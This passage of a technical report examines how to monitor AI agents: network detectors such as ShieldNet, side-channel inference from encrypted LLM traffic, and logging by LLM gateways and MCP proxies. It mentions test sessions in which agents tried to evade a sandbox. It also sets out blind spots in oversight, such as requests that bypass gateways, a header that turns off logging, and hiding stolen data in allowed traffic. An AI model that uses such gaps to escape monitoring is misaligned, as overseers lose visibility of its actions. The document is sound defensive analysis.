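| ShieldNet | Traffic | 0.022 | 0.998 | 99.7% |

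ShieldNet detects almost all malicious tools with a low false positive rate, and no other detector in the table comes close. F1 means little on this test set, because the untrained Qwen3 flagged harmless tools more often than malicious ones, yet has a higher F1 than GPT-5.2 on the same traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns against performance measures that don't account for unbalanced data or the need for few false alarms, and F1 has both faults here.

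The two models that read only inputs and outputs flagged malicious tools about as often as harmless ones. This was almost inevitable, because Cursor Agent had kept the evidence out of the inputs and outputs. The result confirms that such attacks exist and that transcripts don't expose them, but it doesn't measure how well transcript monitoring works against other attacks.

Suricata, a widely used open-source intrusion detector, raised no false alarms but missed about 97% of the malicious tools. ShieldNet's developers attribute this to such systems being designed for company networks, while MCP tools behave differently. The comparison of ShieldNet with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on traffic is somewhat uneven, since ShieldNet's model had trained on thousands of similar samples and the GPT models had only a prompt.

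The developers also tested ShieldNet on 17 categories of servers and three attack techniques that they had left out of the training data. On the new server categories, its false positive rate was 0.026 and its F1 was 0.998. F1 is more informative for the attack techniques because the cases in that test were better balanced, with malicious ones making up a little under 40%. ShieldNet's F1 was 0.981 and 0.982 on two of the techniques and 0.949 on the third, in which the attacker hides commands in ordinary web traffic. The last score implies that it missed about 6% of those attacks.

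The marker that confirmed each attack may have made the test easier. This marker could be a ping, and the trace of the clock tool contains one just after the SNMP queries. If the developers left the markers in the traffic they gave the classifier, it could have learned to recognize attacks by them, even attacks that were otherwise new to it. But it can't have relied on the marker alone. Harmless tools have no marker, so its false positives would not then have risen so sharply in the test without decryption.

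All these figures describe whole tools. ShieldNet flags a tool if it flags any trace, or recorded traffic from one run, of that tool. On single traces, its false positive rate was 0.008 and its F1 was 0.995. Each additional run is another chance to flag a harmless tool by mistake. If errors were independent, about three runs would raise the false positive rate from 0.008 to the 0.022 in the table for whole tools. A company that runs the same harmless tool hundreds of times would therefore be much more likely to flag it than the test suggests, unless it judges each run separately.

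ShieldNet made interactions between user and agent take 21% longer, so a 30-second task would take a little over 36 seconds. The other traffic-based detectors added 23% to 69%. The two GPT models added about 11% when they read only inputs and outputs.

### Removing decryption

The developers then removed parts of ShieldNet to see how much each contributed. The calculated column is again based on the assumption that about 95% of cases are malicious.

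| Version | False positive rate | F1 | Malicious tools caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.022 | 0.998 | 99.7% |
| Without decryption | 0.896 | 0.977 | About 100% |
| Without decryption or event extraction | 0.386 | 0.829 | 72% |

Without decryption, ShieldNet flagged nine out of ten harmless tools as malicious. Its F1 score barely fell, to 0.977, because it still caught nearly all the malicious tools and harmless ones make up only about 5% of the test set. SafeNID, which flagged every tool, scored almost the same, at 0.974.

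ShieldNet's developers explain that the classifier often misclassified harmless encrypted agent traffic as data theft. An agent regularly sends its model service long messages that contain whole files. When such a message is encrypted, the classifier can't read the question and list of tools inside, and can detect only an upload to an outside address.

When the developers also removed event extraction, the false positive rate fell, but ShieldNet missed more than a quarter of the malicious tools. The raw packets exceeded the 32,000 tokens the model can read at once, so the developers had to cut the traces short and lost part of the evidence.

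The developers do not say whether they retrained the classifier for these tests. If they didn't, some of the false alarms may come from applying a model trained on decrypted events to encrypted ones. The test would then show how ShieldNet performs without decryption, and a detector designed for encrypted traffic might do better.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, trained existing traffic classifiers on the packet headers, sizes and timing of agent sessions. One classifier flagged 85% of the malicious sessions and 1.1% of the harmless ones, while another flagged only 20% of the malicious sessions but none of the harmless ones. The test had just 20 malicious sessions, in which agents carried out harmful tasks, such as attacking a website, rather than using tools with hidden code. Still, the results suggest that encryption doesn't have to lead to a false positive rate near 90%.

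### How many alarms would be right

A real company would have far fewer malicious tools than the benchmark, and this changes what an alarm means. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to this problem in 2000. If *b* is the share of events that are malicious, the probability that an alarm is right is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose a company's agents run tools 10,000 times a day and 10 of those runs are malicious. Suppose also that ShieldNet catches all 10 and that the published rates for tools apply to single runs.

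| | With decryption | Without decryption |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.022 | 0.896 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 220 | 8,951 |
| Malicious runs flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| F1 on this workload | 0.083 | 0.002 |

With decryption, the security team would investigate about 23 alarms for each real attack, which is a lot of work but perhaps possible in a large company. Without decryption, it would investigate nearly 900, which is little better than checking every run. The two versions had similar F1 scores on the benchmark, but on this workload both score poorly, and the version with decryption scores about 37 times as high as the one without.

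The false positive rate for single traces, 0.008, arguably fits this example better. It would produce 80 false alarms a day, and one alarm in nine would be right. The rate would have to fall to about 0.001 for half the alarms to be right.

Axelsson doubted that people would tolerate even that. Based on research on operators in power stations and factories, he thought most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. In his example, a small computer installation has two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct.

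False alarms may be easier to handle than these totals suggest if a few unusual but harmless tools cause most of them. The security team could investigate each of those tools once and then suppress later alarms about it. But `postmark-mcp` had 15 versions before the one with the backdoor, so the team would have to turn alarms for a tool back on whenever its code changed.

### Attacks that the benchmark leaves out

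The developers chose only techniques that cause network traffic, and they discarded any run in which the marker did not appear in the capture. The detection rates therefore apply only to attacks visible on the network. A tool that deletes files or changes their permissions may send nothing, and the developers say ShieldNet does not cover such damage. They suggest combining ShieldNet with data from the device.

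A tool can also do harm before any agent calls it. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes MCP servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, before the agent's first tool call, they start one program that steals data and another that hijacks the clipboard. A trace that begins with that call would miss the start of the attack. ShieldNet's continuous mode might record it if the capture was already running and the malware used the network.

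Other tools run their code outside the user's device. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* summarises a study by the security company OX Security of software components from July to October 2026. In it, 67% of MCP servers, apparently counting only those OX Security had flagged, ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers. A proxy on the user's device can record requests to such a server and its replies, but not what the server does with the data afterwards. ShieldNet would therefore not capture the hidden connections it depends on.

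Data theft is also harder to detect when it involves no suspicious connection. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built to hide confidential data in requests to a destination it was allowed to contact. In every trial, the tool got past a defence that restricts destinations. A decrypting proxy would capture the stolen data, but the classifier would need to identify which parts of the request didn't belong there.

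### How much the content of tool calls adds

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found that transcripts of tool calls can be very useful when an attack changes the calls or the replies, although ShieldNet's results might suggest that they are of little use. His study uses logs of tool calls, which he calls traffic, and no network packets. An LLM gateway or an MCP proxy could supply such logs.

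Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, based on 80 tasks such as managing files or searching a database. In most of the attacks, the attacker alters both the arguments of a tool call and the tool's reply. For example, the agent may receive "false" where a safety check should have returned "true".

The detectors received metadata and content from each tool call. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its reply and a number derived from the arguments, though this number shows little about what the arguments mean. For the content, a language model turned the first 512 characters of the arguments and of the reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Some detectors also received a graph that linked successive calls, as well as calls that passed data to one another.

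Zavrak measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on the proportion of sessions that are malicious.

| Information and method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Metadata, graph neural network | 0.640 |
| Content, graph neural network | 0.917 |
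| Content, simple neural network without the graph | 0.896 |
| Content, decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.975 |

Content mattered much more than the choice of method. The graph added little, and XGBoost, a standard technique that combines many decision trees, did best without it. XGBoost caught 93% of the attacked sessions and flagged 7% of the harmless ones, which would still produce many false alarms in a company where attacks are rare.

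Zavrak made sure that no task appeared in both the training data and the test data. When he instead divided the sessions at random, the score for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because a detector could identify a task from the tools used and label the session an attack if most training sessions with that task had been attacks. A company that sees a high score for metadata should therefore check how the researchers divided their data.

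Content exposed some attacks better than others. In one test run, the graph neural network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and replies, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the text, even if the new path leads to a secret. Scores were also lower on ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, where the best AUROC was 0.784.

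RAS-Eval may exaggerate the gap between detectors that read metadata and those that read content. Its harmless sessions come from eight language models, but its attacked sessions all come from GLM-4-Flash, so a detector that reads content could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify the model, but content still might. A test on GLM-4-Flash sessions alone would settle this, but he had too few harmless ones to run it.

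His metadata score is also a poor guide to what an observer can infer from encrypted traffic, because it depends on tool names, which TLS hides, not on packet sizes or timing. His detectors judge a session only after it has ended, so they can support an investigation but can't stop an attack in progress.

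## What encrypted traffic reveals without decryption

An organisation that does not decrypt its agents' traffic can still record which machines connect to which services, how much data passes in each direction, and when. Researchers have used this metadata to identify models, agents and broad kinds of task, often with high accuracy in the laboratory. They have much less evidence that metadata can show whether an unknown program is an agent, and they did not recover the text of a command in any of their experiments.

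### What stays visible

Suppose nobody decrypts the ticket request from the build example. A sensor between the laptop and the internet can still record the following:

| Record | What it shows | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| DNS query | That the laptop is looking up `tracker.example.com` | Encrypted DNS, unless the company runs the DNS server |
| Destination address | Which machine receives the traffic | A VPN, a relay or a shared delivery network |
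| Server name in the TLS handshake | Which service the laptop wants | Encrypted Client Hello |
| Handshake fingerprint | Which TLS software the client probably uses | Software that imitates another program's handshake |
| Packet sizes | Roughly how long each message is | Padding and batching |
| Packet timing | When each side sends, and how long it waits | Delays and dummy packets |

The fingerprint comes from the client's opening message, which lists the encryption methods and optional features, called extensions, that its software supports. JA3, which engineers at Salesforce published in 2017, combines the TLS version, the encryption methods, the extensions and two lists about elliptic curves into a short hash. In 2023 Chrome began to shuffle its extensions on every connection, so its JA3 hash kept changing. The security company FoxIO then released JA4, which sorts the lists before hashing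 them. A JA4 fingerprint also starts with a readable part, such as `t13d1516h2`, which stands for TCP, TLS 1.3, a server name, 15 encryption methods, 16 extensions and HTTP/2.

A fingerprint rarely identifies an agent. An agent written in Python usually has the same fingerprint as other Python programs that use the same library. A fingerprint can still show that the program contacting a model service is probably not the employee's browser.

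Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name by encrypting the client's real opening message and placing it inside an outer one. The client fetches the service's public key for this from DNS. The only server name in the outer message is a public one, typically that of the company hosting the service. If that company hosts thousands of sites, the sensor can't identify from the handshake which one the laptop is contacting.

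Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) encrypts the server name that a client sends when it opens a connection, but a network sensor can still see the destination address, the packet sizes, the timing and a fingerprint of the outer ClientHello message. The sensor can also read the service's name if the client sent its DNS query unencrypted. ECH does little to hide a model provider that has its own range of addresses, because the address identifies the provider. A company can also set its DNS server to withhold the ECH key, and clients then normally send the server name unencrypted.

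### Why model traffic is unusually revealing

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Services usually send the pieces as they become ready so that the user can start reading. OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* describes these pieces as chunks that arrive as server-sent events, which are small messages within one long web response. Encryption barely changes their length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

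size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant. If each packet holds one token, the packet sizes therefore reveal the token lengths.

In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky worked out the length of each token from encrypted traffic and trained a language model to guess sentences that fit those lengths. According to Canale and Soulis, the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the attack as ineffective today, because several providers now pad their packets or send tokens in batches. Later attacks look for patterns in the reply as a whole.

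Agents add their own traffic pattern because they send the model nothing while a tool runs, then upload the result. Different tools also leave different traces. Li and colleagues found that when Claude Code searches the web, most of the traffic goes to the model service, which carries out the search. When it fetches a page, the user's machine looks up the site and downloads the content.

Here is an invented exchange in which an agent reads the last 40 lines of a log, without the empty packets that only confirm receipt:

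```
Time (s)   Direction   Bytes
0.00       out           310
0.90       in            142
0.94       in            139
0.98       in            147
1.02       in            141
1.75       out         1,400
1.75       out         1,400
1.76       out           620
2.80       in            140
2.84       in            145
2.88       in            138
2.92       in            144
```

Most classifiers need an input of fixed size, but sessions vary in length. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, present AgentPrint, a system that identifies agents from encrypted traffic. It divides each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time and counts the packets and bytes in each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers per session. With slices of one second, the invented exchange becomes:

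| Second | Packets out | Bytes out | Packets in | Bytes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 310 | 3 | 428 |
| 1–2 | 3 | 3,420 | 1 | 141 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 567 |

Other classifiers use bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. This exchange has four: 310 bytes out, 569 in, 3,420 out and 567 in. A 0.73-second pause separates the second and third. An analyst could reasonably guess that a tool ran during the pause and returned about 3 KB, since a person is unlikely to read a reply and type that much in under a second. But the sizes and timing don't show whether the agent listed a folder or read a password file of about the same size.

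### Is it an agent?

The destination is the best clue, because a connection to a model provider's address shows that some program is using a model. Canale and Soulis explain that this clue often fails because many providers share a delivery network with unrelated services, aggregators resell many providers' models under one name, and a relay can offer a provider's interface under any domain. Even when the destination is certain, the program may be a chatbot or a translation script rather than an agent, and a network sensor can't identify which process opened the connection.

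The rhythm of replies, pauses and uploads might separate agents from other users of a model. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, sorting sessions with ChatGPT's custom agents into five kinds: calls to an outside service, document analysis, image generation, links for the user to follow, and plain text. They report an F1 score of 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix, and don't explain the difference.

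All of those sessions were with a known AI service, so the test did not include ordinary software that behaves similarly, such as a build tool that downloads instructions, works locally and uploads results. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a non-AI equivalent, the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. None of these traffic experiments gives a false positive rate for telling the two apart, which is probably the first thing a security team would want to know.

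Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, recommends using addresses and ports to map agents' normal connections, then allowing each agent only those. The map could also reveal when an agent contacts a code repository it has never used. But he offers no measurements, and the process-level detail he describes has to come from the device.

### Which agent, model or task?

For AgentPrint, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 popular GPTs, the custom agents that users build and share on ChatGPT. They prepared 150 prompts for each, had an automated browser enter them from three cloud machines in Singapore, and captured the encrypted traffic. A neural network then had to name the GPT. The scores are F1 averaged over the GPTs:

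| Test | Traffic with ChatGPT only | All traffic during the session |
|---|---|---|
| The user visits only the 50 GPTs | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| The user may also visit other GPTs | 0.812 | 0.848 |

OpenAI's servers run the GPTs' tools, so most of the evidence came from pauses and response sizes. Including other traffic helped identify some GPTs because they send the user to distinctive outside sites. GPTs that mostly produce plain text were harder to tell apart.

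The design made the task easier than it would be in normal use. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs without special capabilities, wrote prompts that would trigger each agent's main function, and discarded text-only replies shorter than 500 characters. Someone who asks an email-writing agent a quick health question would produce much less distinctive traffic.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they use. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs that language models can assist, the right occupational category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, but their data came from a survey about which GPTs they would use at work, not from captured traffic. The researchers added errors to the survey data at AgentPrint's error rate.

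The result for real people is also weaker than it looks. Of the 49 participants, 33 were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers, so always guessing those three categories would have been right 67% of the time. But with a single guess, the method was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager".

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, also tested models and tasks. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, for a total of 60,000 recordings. They also had teams of two to five agents work on ten kinds of task, including coding, bargaining, contract analysis and database problems. The classifier received only packet sizes, directions and times.

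| What the observer guesses | Random guessing | Accuracy in the detailed results | Accuracy in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models | 10% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| Which of six kinds of prompt | 16.7% | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| Which of ten kinds of team task | 10% | 85.3% to 86.0% | Up to 90.7% |

Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain why the two sets of figures differ. The lower ones are safer to use, because the text describes how they arose.

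The classifier identified the model with 94.2% accuracy from traffic bursts alone. It could separate two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, so the traffic reflects a model's later training and the way it is served, not just its architecture. The classifier identified the kind of prompt with 67.4% accuracy from reply traffic alone. It most often confused code generation with mathematical reasoning, since both tend to produce long answers in several steps.

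An observer could often identify the team's task from the traffic of only some of its agents. With one agent visible, accuracy was 66.5% when the agents talked to each other directly and 78.0% when a central planner coordinated them. With up to four visible, it rose to 84.3% and 85.9%, respectively. These results matter for a company whose sensor covers only some of its machines.

Li and colleagues got less impressive results, but their sessions were closer to real work. They recorded 3,114 sessions in which agents carried out 20 tasks, and tested 13 existing classifiers on them. The best classifier identified which of five scenarios a session belonged to 72.7% of the time, and the worst 43.1%. About a third of the sessions were general question answering, so always guessing that scenario would have scored roughly 33%. The classifiers often confused general question answering with assessing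 scientific evidence, because both consist mostly of searching, reasoning and writing an answer.

Harmful intent was harder to detect when it didn't change the traffic. Attacking a website involves scanning and many unusual requests, and four of the classifiers caught nearly every session in which an agent did this. The same four missed every session in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to evade a sandbox. Without the decryption keys, those sessions closely resembled ordinary programming.

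### What is the conversation about?

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked 28 models each version 100 times. For comparison, they also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The money laundering questions used for testing had wordings that were not in the classifiers' training data.

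The area under the precision-recall curve reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every target conversation above all the others. By this measure, classifiers scored above 97% on encrypted traffic from seventeen models, between 82% and 84% on traffic from Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% on traffic from Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models they report 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations, which would mean no false alarms at all. At this ratio, the base-rate formula applied earlier to ShieldNet becomes

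*r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*),

where *r* is again the share caught and *f* the false positive rate.

The 100% figure depends on very few test cases. For GPT-4.1 mini, the projected precision is 100% when the classifier catches 20% of the target conversations, but 10.5% when it catches half. Putting *r* = 0.5 into the formula gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,350. Since 2,350 is almost exactly a fifth of the number of Quora questions, the drop to 10.5% probably reflects a single false alarm in the test. One false alarm at the 20% level would have reduced the precision there from 100% to 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections, though they also found that more training data made the attack stronger.

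The sites an agent visits can also reveal what it is researching. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) shows that an observer can infer prompts and personal traits from the sequence of domains a research agent contacts, together with packet sizes and timing. If an agent looks up a cancer clinic, a drug database and a patients' forum in a row, an observer can infer most of what the user is asking about from the domains alone. *SkillWatermark* points out that this kind of attack fails when the user has a VPN, because the VPN hides the domain names.

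### Which command did the model send?

Li and colleagues come closest to testing this. They divided their sessions into steps and sorted these into 47 groups, such as search, code creation and source code retrieval. Eight classifiers each put between 35.5% and 46.2% of the 2,101 test steps in the right group. Labelling every step "search" would have scored 25%. Ten common groups made up 72% of the steps but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers, so the classifiers mostly failed to recognise rare actions.

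Even a correct label doesn't identify the specific command, since "code creation" covers both unit tests and malware. Li and colleagues also used the agents' own logs to mark where each step began, but a network observer would have to guess those boundaries from the traffic.

In principle, the token-length attack could work on commands, because a tool call is also text that the model produces token by token. But its published success rates are for chat replies, where the general meaning can be enough for an attacker. Commands leave less room for error, since names such as `build.log` and `audit.log` have the same length but refer to different files.

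Recognising a text from a known list is easier than reading a new one. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study of speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Correct guesses arrive together, so the pattern of packets depends on the text. An observer could tell which of 50 prompts a user had sent more than 75% of the time when the model's replies varied little. With more varied replies, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the decoding scheme. An agent that repeats a few fixed routines might be vulnerable to this attack, but the study doesn't show that an observer could read a new command.

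### From the laboratory to a real network

All of these experiments give the observer advantages that a company's sensor would not have. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer knows where each interaction starts and ends. Several Codex conversations may share one connection, and TLS hides the labels that would separate their packets.

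An open-world test includes traffic from GPTs or models that were not in the training data. AgentPrint's score fell only slightly in such a test, but the unfamiliar GPTs supplied just 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 from the 50 known ones. ChatGPT had more than 755,000 GPTs in October 2024. The 50 in the study received two thirds of all visits to the top 500, and this concentration helps the attacker. Pouryousef and colleagues ran no open-world test, so the correct model was always among the candidates. Their accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2% when they increased the number of candidates from 5 to 20.

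Real networks also delay packets unpredictably. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, although their title refers to cloud services. They captured the teams' traffic on an interface inside that machine, so the timing was cleaner than it would be across the internet. McDonald and Bar Or used commercial services over the internet, where timing alone was often a weak signal. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% with packet sizes and 64% with timing.

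A system's traffic fingerprint changes when the system changes. In the tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, rewording the prompts reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the randomness of the replies reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. A classifier trained on agent teams with one structure identified the tasks of teams with the other structure only 52% of the time. A company would probably have to collect new training data whenever a provider updated its model or developers reorganised their agents.

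As with ShieldNet, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when malicious sessions are rare. The classifier that caught 85% of malicious sessions in Li and colleagues' tests also flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 10 of a company's 10,000 daily sessions were malicious, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. The 1.1% comes from only 2 of 189 harmless sessions, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

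### Padding, batching and who benefits

Providers can make their traffic less revealing in three main ways. They can add random characters to each piece of a reply, send several tokens together, or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o mini, which turned out to be unusually hard to protect:

| Measure | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
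| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested. Dummy packets keep replies fast but double or triple the traffic. They think that padding probably makes their attack impractical for now, even though its score remains high.

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024 in response to the token-length attack. After McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably for reasons unrelated to security. The Whisper Leak results all predate the fixes, so they overstate the risk at providers that have since acted.

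These measures are less effective against attacks that use patterns across a whole session. Padding a token by a few bytes doesn't hide a ten-second wait for an image or the upload of a large file. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on packet size or volume, their classifier still identified the team's task 54.0% to 58.7% of the time. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that no efficient system can reduce leakage to zero, and notes that sending data at a constant rate more than doubles the bandwidth. It recommends capping the extra traffic, for example at 10%, and minimising leakage within that limit.

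Li and colleagues present traffic analysis as a way for companies to oversee agents without reading private content, while Zhang and colleagues treat much the same technique as an attack on users. A company's sensor, an internet provider and a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can all observe the same packets. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* documents a setting that turns padding off to save bandwidth, for customers who trust the network between themselves and OpenAI. A company could use this setting to make its own agents easier to monitor, but it would help anyone else on the route monitor them just as much.

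A company can usually decrypt the traffic, send it through a gateway or install software on the device. ShieldNet's false positive rate of nearly 90% without decryption suggests how much accuracy a company may lose if it does none of these. An eavesdropper has only the metadata, so padding hinders eavesdroppers more than it hinders most security teams. The exception is a company that monitors only metadata to avoid reading its employees' conversations.

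## What LLM gateways record, and which routes avoid them

An LLM gateway can log every command that a model sends to an agent through it, without intercepting encrypted connections. It records nothing when an agent connects to a model by another route.

Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* describes how to collect gateway logs in Splunk, a product that security teams use to store and search logs. Soto's *TA LLM Gateway* (2026) provides a downloadable Splunk add-on that puts the logs of two gateways, LiteLLM and Bifrost, into a common format.

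### Pointing an agent at a gateway

Claude Code needs two settings, which Anthropic documents as environment variables. Here they are with invented values:

```
export ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=https://models.example.org
export ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN=developer-4821
```

The first replaces the address of Anthropic's model service with the gateway's address. The second is a credential that the gateway's operator gives the developer. Claude Code then opens a TLS connection to `models.example.org`, and the gateway decrypts the request because it is the intended recipient. It logs the request and forwards it to the model provider over a second connection, using the company's key. The gateway does not impersonate another site, so it does not need the certificate that a decrypting proxy uses to do so.

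If a developer types these lines into a terminal, they apply only to that session and the programs started from it. An editor opened from the dock does not receive them, so an agent inside the editor may still contact Anthropic directly. Even when an agent is configured correctly, some of its requests bypass the gateway. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists two such requests, one to check whether the agent's fast mode is available and one to check the safety of domains before the agent fetches pages from them.

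### What a log entry holds

Both gateways make a separate entry for each request to a model, so one question from a developer usually produces several. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* and Bifrost's *Built-in Observability* describe similar contents under different names:

| Information | LiteLLM | Bifrost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and earlier conversation | `messages` | Input messages |
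| Model's reply | `response` | Output messages |
| Requested tool and its arguments | Inside `response` | `tool_calls` |
| Result of an earlier tool call | Inside `messages` | Input messages |
| Link between related requests | `trace_id` | `trace_id` |
| Sender | Gateway credential, user, team, IP address | Gateway credential, user, team, optionally IP address |

Administrators can leave out the content and keep only metadata such as the model, cost and number of tokens. With content turned off, Bifrost's own log still keeps the names of requested tools but not their arguments. For a coding agent, this may leave little more than repeated entries of "shell". Bifrost warns that administrators who turn off content only in its own log will still export full prompts and replies to every connected service, including Splunk.

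A client may also be able to keep a request out of a log. LiteLLM documents a request header, `x-litellm-disable-callbacks`, that turns off a named logging destination for that request. Bifrost has a similar header for keeping content out of the log, but ignores it unless an administrator has allowed such overrides.

### Reconstructing a sequence of commands

Here are simplified entries for the first two requests in the failed-build example, with invented values:

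```
{"id": "req-1", "trace_id": "t-77", "startTime": "09:14:02",
 "input": "Why did last night's build fail?",
 "tool_calls": [{"id": "call_a", "name": "shell",
    "arguments": {"command": "tail -n 200 build.log"}}]}

{"id": "req-2", "trace_id": "t-77", "startTime": "09:14:07",
 "input": {"call_id": "call_a",
           "output": "... test_checkout FAILED ..."},
 "tool_calls": [{"id": "call_b", "name": "find_last_pass",
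    "arguments": {"test": "test_checkout"}}]}
```

An analyst can search for the `trace_id`, sort the entries by time and match each result to the call with the same identifier. All four entries together give this sequence:

| Entry | Result the agent reported | Command the model then requested |
|---|---|---|
| `req-1`, 09:14:02 | None | `shell`: `tail -n 200 build.log` |
| `req-2`, 09:14:07 | The log, with a failed checkout test | `find_last_pass`: `test_checkout` |
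| `req-3`, 09:14:11 | The test last passed on Tuesday | `create_ticket`: "Checkout test fails" |
| `req-4`, 09:14:15 | Ticket 318 | None, because the model answers the developer |

This works only if the entries share an identifier. LiteLLM has a separate field for the session, but fills it only when an administrator turns on a setting. Claude Code sends its own session identifier in a header on every request. It also sends an identifier for each subagent, an agent that the main one starts to handle part of a task. LiteLLM stores custom headers that begin with `x-`, and Bifrost can copy chosen headers into its log, so analysts can use these identifiers to separate agents that work in parallel.

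Entries can also go missing. Bifrost's connector sends each entry to Splunk after the request has finished and, by default, drops entries if Splunk is slow or unreachable. If it dropped `req-2`, the lost command would still appear in `req-3` if the agent resends the whole conversation each time. If the agent sends only new items, `req-3` would include the answer "Tuesday" but not the call that produced it. Administrators can reduce such losses by having Splunk confirm each batch, so that Bifrost resends unconfirmed batches a limited number of times.

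### What the log leaves out

Entry `req-1` shows only that the model requested the `tail` command. The evidence that the laptop ran it is the output in `req-2`, which the agent program supplied.

Claude Code can also send an optional header that lists the tools that ran and how long each took. The value `Bash=742;Read=9` means that the shell tool ran for 742 milliseconds and the file-reading tool for 9. Anthropic leaves this header off by default when the agent uses a gateway, because some proxies reject unknown headers. The header covers at most 32 calls. It is never sent with the first request of a new prompt, so if a user interrupts the agent after a command and types a new instruction, the gateway never receives that command's running time. The agent program reports the times itself, so a modified agent could falsify them.

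The log also doesn't show what a command changed, such as the files that `python cleanup.py` deleted or the connections it opened. It doesn't contain the script's code unless the model wrote or read it earlier in the conversation. An LLM gateway also wouldn't have recorded `postmark-mcp` secretly copying emails.

Soto says gateways could provide "end-to-end visibility" into an agent's decisions and actions, but only in a "properly instrumented" system. In such a system, the log also includes document retrievals, memory access and the later effects of each action. A gateway that only relays requests to a model cannot observe these, so the agent and its tools have to report them. The claim is reasonable with that condition, but most of the visibility then comes from the instrumentation rather than the gateway.

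Soto's articles give no detection rates or false positive rates. The add-on's ready-made event types flag errors, high token use, activity outside working hours and retries. A hijacked agent that ran three short, successful commands during working hours would trigger none of them. Analysts can write their own searches of prompts and tool calls, and Soto demonstrates one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The add-on is new, and Splunk's app store lists version 0.3.7, from July 2026, with 14 downloads.

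### MCP proxies

LiteLLM can also log the calls it forwards to MCP servers. Each log entry contains the tool's name, its arguments and the server, but includes the tool's result only if the operator writes code to record it.

An MCP proxy does for tool-side traffic what an LLM gateway does for model-side traffic. CrowdStrike's *Agentic Collectors* describes one that also works with local servers that use stdio. An administrator changes the command with which the agent starts the server:

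```
Before: uvx mcp-server-git --repository <path>

After:  npx -y @crowdstrike/aidr-mcp-proxy --
        uvx mcp-server-git --repository <path>
```

The agent starts the proxy, which starts the server. The proxy relays messages between the agent and the server and sends their content to CrowdStrike's service for logging. In CrowdStrike's example, a short session in log-only mode produces three entries: the list of tools, the tool's input and its output. To cover a remote MCP server, the administrator adds a helper program that makes the server look local.

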